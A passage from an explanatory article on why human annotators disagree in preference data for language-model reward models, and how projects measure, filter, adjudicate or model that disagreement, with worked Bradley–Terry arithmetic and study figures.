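Even a strong pattern among the other pairings could have several explanations. Chew and colleagues note that two annotators might agree because they share a shortcut, such as giving too much weight to words that appear in both sentences, because they learned from the same examples, or because they both know more about the subject than the other annotators do. The researchers therefore regard the test as evidence of human label variation, not proof, and so far they have applied it only to this type of task. Distinguishing a shared shortcut from a shared interpretation would require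 reading the reasons the annotators gave.

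## What do split votes say about human preference data?

The annotators in VariErr judged what a text implies, so other people could often check their reasons against the text. A worker who compares two chatbot answers says only which is better, and there is often no recorded correct answer to check that choice against. Workers mainly choose one answer or the other, although many forms also let them declare a tie or say how strongly they prefer an answer.

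For many preference comparisons, the variation ratio v is 0 because only one person voted. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) collected only one label for most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to save money. Their labellers ranked four to nine answers to each request. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, all from one person, so v is 0 for each even if half of all labellers would have chosen differently. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that extra votes could have shown where their labellers disagreed.

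### A split as a narrow gap in quality

A reward model has to turn these votes into a score for each answer. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a quality score r, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

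The curve is the same as in the Rasch model for exams, except that an answer competes with another answer instead of a student with a question. In a large crowd, v is the share of votes for the less popular answer, so the winner's share is 1 − v. Solving the formula for the difference in scores gives

gap = ln((1 − v)/v)

Suppose v = 0.2. The odds in favour of the more popular answer are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, and the gap is ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

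| How a large crowd splits | v | Gap in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60–40 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 70–30 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 80–20 | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| 90–10 | 0.10 | 2.20 |
| 99–1 | 0.01 | 4.60 |

On this reading, a split vote means that the two answers are nearly equal in quality, and this closeness is all that makes a comparison hard. People's impressions of quality vary a little from one judgement to the next, and the closer the two answers are, the more often this variation decides the vote. The formula has no term for a worker's skill or taste, so a vote for the less popular answer doesn't count as an error or a sign of different values.

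The gaps add up, so the model can predict votes on pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B by 80–20 and B beats C by the same margin, A leads C by 2.77 and should win 94% of the votes. That prediction can fail if people have settled but different tastes. Given those two results, anywhere from 60% to 100% of people could prefer A to C.

How well a reward model learns the gap between two answers' scores depends on which votes it is trained on. The training penalty for each vote is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that vote. If ten votes split 8–2 and the model is trained on all ten, the average penalty is lowest at a gap of 1.39. If the developers keep only the majority answer, or collect only one vote, the penalty for that pair keeps falling as the gap grows past 1.39. Only similar pairs on which the vote went the other way can then limit the gap.

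### How often do people agree?

Researchers usually report how often two people choose the same answer. This rate is one minus pairwise disagreement, and random votes between two options would give 50%. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful and honest of two replies. They described the workers' agreement with Anthropic researchers as poor. They had selected the workers for the quality of their conversations with the model, not for agreement.

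| Early project | Who voted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labellers | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | A labeller and a researcher | 77% |
| Bai and colleagues | A crowdworker and a researcher | About 63% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two labellers who supplied training data | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two labellers who did not | 77.3% |

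Screening labellers did not guarantee more agreement. The InstructGPT labellers who supplied training data had passed a screening test, but they agreed with each other less often than a second group who had not taken it.

For the Reddit summaries, agreement was higher when the two texts differed more, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time on two summaries from the same model, but about 80% of the time when one summary came from a weaker model and the other from a person. Agreement reached about 95% on comparisons the researchers had discussed. Discussion can reveal an overlooked mistake or settle what counts as a good summary, but it can also lead one person to give way to another.

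Later figures vary more widely. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people choosing the more persuasive of two arguments agreed only 56.0% of the time. Three annotators for *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, averaged 57.6% agreement. The two who agreed least, at 49.1%, also had the most different backgrounds, but with only three people that could easily be a coincidence. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 for 400 comparisons of replies in dementia care, which is not comparable with the percentages.

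Part of the variation in agreement comes from the requests. *HREF* (2024) collected four votes on each of 1,752 pairs and found 67.0% agreement overall, with a range of 59.5% to 74.3% across different kinds of request. Agreement also depends on the question workers are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), workers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall judgement, but 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. Some of the disagreement over the overall judgement probably came from how people weighed the two qualities against each other.

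Agreement also rises if researchers discard votes that differ from the rest. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected up to five sets of ratings for each answer, kept the three most alike, and removed annotators considered unreliable. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. Part of such a rise is automatic. If five people choose between two answers, at least three must agree, so keeping the three most similar votes would make every comparison unanimous. *HelpSteer2* used a five-point scale, so some differences could remain. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons. A reader cannot conclude from this that people almost always agreed without knowing how the votes were selected.

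### What an average agreement rate hides

An agreement rate of 72.6%, as among the InstructGPT labellers, fits a dataset in which every comparison splits 84–16. Two workers drawn at random would then agree about 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. It fits equally well if 55% of the comparisons are coin-flips and the other 45% are unanimous:

0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 72.5%

In the first case, the Bradley–Terry gap is about 1.6 for every pair. In the second, more than half the pairs have no gap, and on the rest one answer is so much better that nobody chooses the other. The 84–16 splits could come from either unsure workers who all lean the same way or two groups with firm, opposing preferences.

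| What lies behind the votes | Two workers agree | Three votes are unanimous | Four votes split 2–2 | A worker repeats their own vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans 84–16 on every pair | 73% | 59% | 11% | 73% |
| 55% coin-flips, 45% unanimous | 73% | 59% | 21% | 73% |
| 84% of workers always prefer one answer, 16% the other | 73% | 59% | 11% | 100% |

Three votes per comparison, as in AttuneBench and the dementia-care study, are not enough to distinguish any of these cases. With two options, three votes are either unanimous or split 2–1, and the average agreement rate determines how often each happens. A fourth vote begins to reveal the coin-flips, but separating uncertainty from settled differences between annotators requires having the same annotator judge the same comparison again.

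Stiennon and colleagues' data allow a rough test of how labellers' votes split across pairs. Agreement with the researchers rose from 72% for a single labeller to 77% for the majority answer of three. Assuming researchers lean the same way as labellers, agreement would not rise if every pair were either unanimous or a coin-flip, because a majority predicts a coin-flip no better than a single vote does. It would rise to about 78% if votes split in the same proportion on every pair. The result is much closer to the second prediction, so on many pairs the crowd must have leaned towards one summary without being unanimous. Differences in skill between labellers could also explain part of the rise.

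The same ambiguity affects how researchers judge reward models. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had learned from. Both figures are close to the rate at which labellers agreed with one another, but a model may be able to exceed that rate. A perfect model could predict 84% of the votes if every pair split 84–16, but only 72.5% with the mix of coin-flips and unanimous pairs.

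### Why people preferred different answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the answers to find out why people had disagreed. They obtained the individual votes behind two datasets that had been available only with combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four votes each. Workers chose an answer or a tie, and said whether their preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including some its makers had originally left out because of high disagreement. Three to five workers scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a difference of one point between the two answers as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

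One study counted a pair of answers as diverging if workers preferred different answers, unless every preference was slight. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Chance alone could produce figures this high. If the wider crowd split 84–16 on every pair, about half the pairs would have at least one dissenting vote out of four.

Strong opposing preferences are harder to explain if the two answers were almost equally good, since most people would presumably then have only a slight preference. On 11% of the pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, at least one worker significantly preferred the first answer and at least one significantly preferred the second. However, a worker could also have a strong preference because they misread an answer.

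Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes for the disagreement. Three of the researchers then coded 50 more pairs from each, with moderate agreement (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). A pair could have more than one cause.

| Type | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
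| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Error | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer had 356 words while the other had 53. Another user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person and the other showed a command prompt, as a real server might, and the request allows both.

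More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not annotator errors.

The categories show that people often had a defensible reason to disagree, but it is less certain that those reasons decided their votes. The researchers coded only pairs on which people disagreed. If answers differed in length just as often on pairs where everyone agreed, length would still appear near the top of the table without having caused any disagreement. Some disagreements in the last row may also reflect worker error, since one person may have noticed a false statement that another missed.

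### Reward models and AI judges on divided pairs

If split votes mean that two answers are nearly equal, a reward model should give them similar scores. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models based on Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model learned from combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's scores from 1 to 5.

| How people voted | Average gap between the predicted scores |
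|---|---|
| Agreed that one answer was better | 1.57 |
| Agreed on a tie | 0.86 |
| Diverged | 1.22 |
| Diverged, with significant preferences both ways | 1.34 |

For diverging pairs, the average gap was about halfway between the averages for agreed preferences and agreed ties. The gap was larger where people had disagreed strongly.

The Bradley–Terry reward models did no better. A pair with significant preferences in both directions had a smaller gap between its two reward scores than another randomly chosen pair only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly less often than chance. Training on every vote instead of the combined label did not help. Reward models that predicted both an average and a range of opinion identified these pairs better.

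These results are evidence against treating every split vote as a sign that the two answers are nearly equal in quality, but the reward models may also have measured quality badly. The Bradley–Terry versions correctly predicted only 65% to 68% of individual votes. Even Skywork-Reward, a much larger model from another team, assigned the higher-scoring answer an average 76% chance of winning on pairs that most workers had called a tie. If a model predicts a clear winner where most workers agreed on a tie, its scores are poor evidence of whether the answers in divided pairs are close in quality.

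Developers also use language models to judge which of two answers is better. Zhang and colleagues tested how often such a model picked a winner instead of declaring a tie.

| How people voted | Judge named a winner, MultiPref | Judge named a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that one answer was better | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged, with significant preferences both ways | 76.0% | 65.0% |

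The judge was about as decisive on pairs that strongly divided annotators as on pairs they agreed on. Picking a winner on a divided pair is not a mistake in itself, since any one person would often do the same. It becomes a problem when a benchmark adds up thousands of these verdicts and they all favour the same side of a real disagreement.

When people had disagreed and one answer complied while the other refused, the judge chose the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then looked at the 50 requests that their method rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. In 21 of them, some models had complied and others had refused, and the benchmark's AI judge preferred compliance every time. In six others, a model had asked the user what they meant, and the judge preferred a different response in five. A model trained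 to be cautious or to ask for clarification when people disagree would therefore get a lower score.

### Voting again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of whether people keep their preferences. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The model was given some of their personal information for one answer but not for the other. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

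| Original preference | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Not all of the other 32% reversed their choice, because participants could also say that the answers were about the same. Ignoring that option, we would expect 68% if each person leaned 80–20 on every pair (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Within one person's judgements, an 80–20 lean corresponds to the gap of 1.39 from the earlier example. But we would also expect 68% if people were certain about 36% of the pairs and chose at random for the rest.

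Stronger preferences appear to be more stable, as the Bradley–Terry model would suggest, but the sample is too small to be sure. The difference of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 22 points, and the margin is wider still after accounting for all the votes coming from ten people. The researchers nevertheless tested their reward model only on pairs with a "much better" vote.

The study shows that a single vote can be unreliable even when the voter asked the question and knows what they wanted. Hired workers usually have to guess what the user wanted, so their votes could be even less stable. The study cannot show how much people differ from one another, because each pair came from one participant's own history and only that participant judged it.

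### How annotators read the answers

Reading behaviour can reveal hesitation or carelessness at the time of the first vote. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text so that people had to move the mouse over words to read them. They recruited 300 people to judge 1,000 pairs from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data and collected three votes on each pair. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, and the new votes matched the original single labels 59% of the time.

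Annotators who agreed were more likely to have reread part of the text. Those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers, and they read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Both behaviours suggest that some disagreement came from people who found the choice difficult, which fits the idea of a narrow gap between the answers. But the differences are small, and tiredness or hard-to-follow text could also explain slow reading.

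Skimming does not seem to explain much of the disagreement, since annotators who disagreed had read almost the same share of the words as those who agreed (57% and 58%). People did often skip the ends of answers, especially of the answer they rejected, so some annotators could miss a false statement in a last paragraph that others read. The researchers had already removed the few judgements for which people had read less than a tenth of the text. Annotators also read through a small moving window, which may have made them more attentive than they would be in an ordinary labelling job.

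### Do some votes express no preference?

These explanations all assume that a worker has some preference to express, even a weak one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that workers often have none. They draw on decades of survey research, beginning with a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

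Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, someone asked to rate a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model may find it balanced one day and evasive the next. Other inconsistent answers are measurement artefacts, such as a high rating from someone who did not read the reply. In their view, only genuine preferences are suitable for training a model without adjustment. They suggest excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, because asking more people would only add more answers that don't reflect an underlying preference.

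In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies on a scale of up to 100, researchers found 44 cases in which someone had given identical exchanges with the same model scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

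This supports the claim that ratings can be unstable, but it provides little evidence about how common non-attitudes are, because the 44 cases include only inconsistent ratings. In a wider set of 683 near-identical items that the same person had rated twice, 80% of the ratings were less than 15 points apart. The 44 cases also involve scores, not choices between two answers. Someone who gives a greeting 50 points one day and 100 the next might still choose it over a rude reply both times.

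The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues counted all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks as non-attitudes because they could not think of a plausible reason to prefer one score to another. They counted an equally large change on a political question as a constructed preference. They acknowledge that non-attitudes and constructed preferences can produce the same ratings, and that they inferred the difference from the content.

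Even if many votes are coin-flips, whether they harm a reward model depends on whether they lean in a particular direction. If 30% of voters toss a coin and the rest favour A by 90–10, A still wins 78% of the votes, though the gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.27. With enough votes, a pair on which nobody has a preference would correctly get a gap of 0. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to train on a weak preference, such as choosing A three times out of four. Their case is strongest if people without a real preference follow something irrelevant, such as the wording or the order of the answers.

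They found signs of such a bias in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100, but rated a reworded version 0. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

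Some of this pattern could come from the scale, because a person who rates nearly every dangerous request close to 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. Strict raters would then look more consistent even if their opinions were no more settled. Removing annotators at random would also change the result of some close votes, so the 18.6% should be compared with the figure for random removal before it is attributed to inconsistency.

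In the three-day test, participants choosing between two answers repeated their choice more often than chance would predict, particularly when they had called one answer much better. Many of those votes must therefore have reflected something stable. When their preference was weaker, participants repeated it at close to the rate expected by chance. de Langis and colleagues found no tendency to favour the answer shown first or second, which rules out one simple source of bias in their data. A more direct test would be to have people vote on the same pairs several times, varying the order and wording and including a "no preference" option.

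People may also have no preference because they are happy with either answer. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge separately whether each of three answers to a request was acceptable. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 requests, and for 79% of them, at least two answers had majority support.

That percentage shows that people were willing to accept many answers, not that particular groups supported particular ones. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the requests would have had two or more answers with majority support.

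Chua and colleagues give the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, then joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. If workers had to choose between the two dates and split evenly, a Bradley–Terry reward model would correctly learn that neither answer was more popular, but not that each was right about a different event.

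## What should be done with tasks on which workers disagree?

The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. If workers split between 1957 and 1963 as the date of Malaysia's independence, the requester can fix the question by specifying which event it means. Collecting more votes on the old question would only measure the split more precisely. If two tired workers misread a clear photo, more votes may be enough. A project team has to choose a response when collecting votes, settling the labels, and training a model.

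### Collecting more votes only where votes split

Giving every task the same number of votes wastes money on the easy ones. Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *How Many Workers to Ask?*, give the example of judging whether facebook.com is a good search result for "facebook", which needs one or two workers at most. They propose a rule for deciding after each vote whether to buy another. After t votes, the requester stops if the top answer leads the runner-up by at least

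C√t − εt

votes, and otherwise asks one more worker. The rule uses a square root because an evenly divided crowd typically gives one answer a lead of about √t votes by chance, or five votes after 25. A higher C demands a bigger lead, which costs more but causes fewer mistakes. The ε term relaxes the demand as votes accumulate, so that the requester doesn't spend a fortune on tasks that are nearly tied.

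The table follows two photos with C = 2 and ε = 0.2.

| Votes so far | Lead needed | First photo | Second photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | Dog (lead of 1) | Dog (lead of 1) |
| 2 | 2.43 | Dog (lead of 2) | Deer (tie) |
| 3 | 2.86 | Dog (lead of 3), stop | Dog (lead of 1) |
| 4 | 3.20 | – | Dog (lead of 2) |
| 5 | 3.47 | – | Dog (lead of 3) |
| 6 | 3.70 | – | Dog (lead of 4), stop |

One early vote for "deer" doubles the cost of the second photo. A photo with a 6–3–1 vote would need an eleventh worker, because "dog" leads by three and the rule demands 4.32. With these settings the lead needed peaks at five, after 25 votes, and falls to zero after 100, so even a perfectly divided task ends there. (The published rule also rounds the lead up or down at random to a whole number.)

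Abraham and colleagues tested the adaptive rule on 800 language tasks with ten votes each. Majority vote with all ten votes was wrong on about 11% of the tasks. The adaptive rule had about the same error rate with an average of six votes per task.

They also studied 250,000 answers from 3,000 workers on Microsoft's internal labelling platform. They took the majority answer as correct and sorted the workers, and separately the tasks, into nine equal groups by error rate. The table shows how many percentage points higher a group's error rate was than the best group's.

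| Tasks | Second-best workers | Middle group | Worst workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest ninth | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Middle ninth | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| Hardest ninth | 19 | 29 | 50 |

Almost anyone can do the easy tasks, so good workers are most useful on the tasks that stay open. In a refined version of the rule, each further vote on a task raises the weight of good workers by 5% and lowers that of bad workers by 5%, because a task that is still open after many votes is probably hard. This weighting did better than equal weights in simulations. Part of the pattern in the table, however, follows from how easy tasks are defined. They are the tasks on which few people differed from the majority, which leaves little room for differences between workers.

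Adaptive collection works well when workers disagree because some make mistakes, or because the task is hard but most still lean towards the right answer. Abraham and colleagues define the correct answer as the one workers are most likely to give, so the rule would settle on Sydney as the capital of Australia if most workers believed it was. Where people legitimately differ, adaptive collection spends the most money on tasks that have no right answer. It also distorts the variation ratio, as the NetEaseCrowd data suggested. A requester who also wants to measure disagreement can collect a fixed number of votes on each task in a random sample.

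### Sending split tasks to experts

At some point, asking an expert becomes cheaper than adding more workers. Burke and Klein (2021), in *Confident in the Crowd*, simulated yes-or-no questions that ordinary workers answered correctly about 60% of the time and experts about 85%, at five times the price. If workers erred independently, five of them would cost as much as one expert but produce a correct majority only 68% of the time, and matching the expert would take about 25. Their system adds workers until the estimated probability of the leading answer passes a threshold, such as 90%, and asks an expert if the available workers aren't enough to reach it. Majority vote with 21 workers per question was right on 71% of questions, and weighted voting on 78%. The best version of the adaptive system was about 10% more accurate than weighted voting and cost less. Experts may be harder to identify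 in practice than in the simulation.

Researchers call the review of disputed labels adjudication. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a paper on errors in AI-written medical answers, uses both medical experts, who rely on training and judgement, and fact-checkers, who compare the answers with authoritative publications. A fact-checker can look up the usual dose of a drug, but a clinician should decide whether leaving out a rare side effect counts as an error. The adjudicators also read comments on the errors that others flagged, which helps them notice errors they would have missed but makes their verdicts less independent.

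Adjudication can take a lot of time even when agreement rates are high. For *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), two annotators checked AI models' reasoning step by step. They agreed on at least 95% of cases for every yes-or-no question, yet 823 of 2,598 responses (31.7%) went to a further annotator, because a single disputed step sent the whole response to adjudication. If annotators agree on each judgement 95% of the time, a response that requires seven independent judgements has a 30% chance of at least one dispute.

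In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), annotators gave each of 120 conversations three yes-or-no labels, such as whether the AI agent had followed the company's policy. They disagreed on at least one label in 62 conversations and met to discuss the evidence in those conversations, which settled all 80 disputed labels. A meeting costs more than a third vote, but annotators have to say what they saw, which can reveal that one of them missed something or that the rule was unclear.

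An expert's verdict is worth paying for when expertise helps answer the question. If two workers disagree about whether a gift guide should run to 53 words or 356, a senior annotator's decision only adds another preference.

### Rewriting the instructions

When the question itself divides people, settling tasks one at a time is slow, because the next similar task will divide them again. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, propose finding the unclear cases before the main job starts:

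1. Workers look for examples whose correct label seems ambiguous under the draft instructions, and describe each problem with a short tag.
2. The requester decides how to label some of these examples, and the system adds them to the instructions.
3. Workers label the full dataset with the new instructions.

For the street scene that divided workers between "inside city" and "tall building", the requester might decide that a street with several buildings is always "inside city". Pradhan and colleagues tried six image-labelling tasks on Mechanical Turk and found that the clarified instructions improved accuracy. Accuracy on an ambiguous task means giving the answer the requester wanted, so the result shows that examples communicate a decision well, but not that the decision was right.

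The workers can also write the rule. In Chen and Zhang's experiment, guidelines reduced disagreement among people who were individually confident. Each discussion had to produce a guideline for future cases as well as a verdict on the current one, so the time spent on one dispute could help with many others.

Better instructions do not always end disagreement. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) cites an earlier project on labels for text and images which found that neither clearer guidelines nor stricter control of workers could simply resolve ambiguous cases. In Nakamura and colleagues' test on Cold War memos, the improved instructions reduced disagreement but did not eliminate it. Changing the instructions halfway through a project also leaves two sets of votes on different questions, so the requester has to label the earlier tasks again or record which version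 each worker saw.

### Dropping the tasks that divide people

Many projects remove tasks when they can't settle on a label. This is reasonable for a corrupted image or a garbled request, but riskier when the only problem with a task is that workers disagreed on it.

For *HelpSteer2*, the chip company Nvidia collected more ratings when the first ones differed widely. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart. The average was 3.41 people per sample, so about a fifth of the samples must have needed the extra two. Nvidia kept only the three closest ratings, which could change an answer's score considerably. A conference presentation of *HelpSteer2* gives the example of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, where this lowers the average from 0.8 to 0.

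The last filter removed an answer and the one it was paired with if even the answer's three closest ratings were more than two points apart, as with 1, 2 and 4. Nvidia and its contractor allowed differences of up to two points because they accepted that some disagreement comes from taste, not misunderstanding. The filter removed about 10% of the samples and raised weighted kappa for helpfulness from 0.706 to 0.791. Over the whole project, they excluded about half of the ratings they collected.

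A reward model trained on the finished dataset picked the better answer in 88.8% of the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 66.1% for the same model trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one rating per answer. The comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because the new dataset also had different requests, and its answers came from stronger models. RewardBench has one accepted winner per pair, so it doesn't test whether a model has lost the ability to recognise pairs on which people disagree.

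Suppose a developer collects three votes on each of 1,000 preference comparisons and keeps only the unanimous ones. Eight hundred of the 1,000 comparisons are about everyday requests, and on each of these 90% of people prefer the same answer. The other 200 are about politics, and people are evenly split on each.

| | Everyday | Political | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons collected | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
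| Comparisons kept, on average | 584 | 50 | 634 |
| Agreement between two workers before filtering | 82% | 50% | 76% |
| Agreement in the filtered data | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement if two new workers judged the kept comparisons | 82% | 50% | 79% |

Political comparisons fall from 20% of the dataset to 8%. Agreement appears to rise from 76% to 100%, but new workers would agree on the remaining comparisons only 79% of the time. Most of the apparent gain comes from selecting votes that happened to match. The 50 remaining political comparisons are perhaps the worst part of the result, because a model trained on them learns to strongly prefer whichever answer three people happened to choose.

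*The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that agreement statistics encourage this practice, because removing dissenting people or labels reliably raises the scores. When Zhang and colleagues put the excluded ratings back into HelpSteer2 to study the causes of disagreement, they measured a weighted kappa of 0.389. That figure may not be directly comparable with 0.791, because they were studying preferences between answers. But they also traced most of the disagreements they examined to matters such as length and format, which suggests that the filter removed many differences of taste along with the mistakes.

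### Keeping the split in the training data

A developer who keeps the divided tasks has to decide what a model should learn from them. Suppose six of ten workers prefer answer A and four prefer answer B, and let p be the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers A. If the dataset records only the majority label, the training loss for the pair is

−ln p

A soft label records the split itself, and the loss becomes

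−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

| Predicted chance that a person prefers A | Gap in reward | Loss with majority label | Loss with soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the majority label, a 6–4 vote has the same effect on training as a 10–0 vote. As with the earlier 8–2 vote, only the soft label penalizes the model for overstating the gap between the two answers.

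Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared soft and majority labels on several datasets in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, a small Bradley–Terry reward model trained on MultiPref chose the preferred answer 59.3% of the time with soft labels and 57.1% with majority labels. The difference in its predicted probabilities was larger. The Brier score is the average squared error of these probabilities, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25. The model scored 0.236 with soft labels and 0.295 with majority labels, so with majority labels it did worse than if it had always predicted 50%. However, soft labels do not always improve accuracy. On RewardBench, the model was 71.7% accurate with soft labels and 75.9% accurate with majority labels.

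Soft labels, which record the share of votes each answer received, suit tasks where people legitimately differ or where two answers are nearly equal. They need several votes per task, and a label based on three or four votes is a rough estimate of how a larger crowd would vote. They also preserve random clicks and other errors.

### Predicting a spread as well as a score

In a Bradley–Terry model, a soft label can only make the gap between two answers smaller. A 6–4 vote leads to a gap of 0.41 whether the answers are almost interchangeable or one of them delights some people and annoys others. A variance-aware reward model tries to separate these cases by predicting two numbers for each answer: a mean score, r, and a spread, s. People's opinions of the answer then follow a bell curve with that mean and spread, and the chance that someone prefers A to B is

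P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Fang and colleagues point out that preferences alone can't determine these means and spreads. If answer A's mean is 0.36 higher than answer B's and both spreads are 1, 60% of people should prefer A. The prediction is also 60% if the difference is 1.08 and both spreads are 3. Multiplying every mean and spread by the same number, or adding a constant to every mean, doesn't change the predicted votes. Since workers compare only answers to the same request, the multiplier could differ between requests, so a larger predicted spread isn't evidence that one request is more divisive than another.

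Their solution is to add information about single answers. For some answers, the developer also records whether the quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one, which amounts to sorting answers into bad, normal and good. Fang and colleagues call these labels anchors. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to the shares of opinion above the low threshold τ₁ and the high threshold τ₂. Then

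s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If 84% of opinions place an answer above the low threshold and 16% place it above the high one, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the mean is 1 and the spread is 1. If the shares for a second answer are 69% and 31%, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is −0.5, so the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. Both answers are average, but people disagree more about the second. A single threshold would not be enough to find both the mean and the spread, because it gives one equation for two unknowns.

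In their experiments, Fang and colleagues got the anchors from models rather than people. They took scores from an existing reward model or from one of two DeepSeek language models acting as judges, and set the thresholds so that fixed shares of the answers fell below and above them. The table shows how often small reward models chose the preferred answer. The last row uses anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

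| Reward model | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-P | HelpSteer3, RewardBench | HelpSteer3, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Mean and spread, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and spread, with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Adding a spread without anchors made little difference, as the mathematics would suggest. With anchors, accuracy rose clearly on RewardBench but hardly at all on PPE-P. The other models in the table had no access to the AI judge's opinions of the answers, so part of the improvement may come from that extra information about quality rather than from a better estimate of the spread. Anchors from an AI judge also don't measure how far human opinions of an answer vary.

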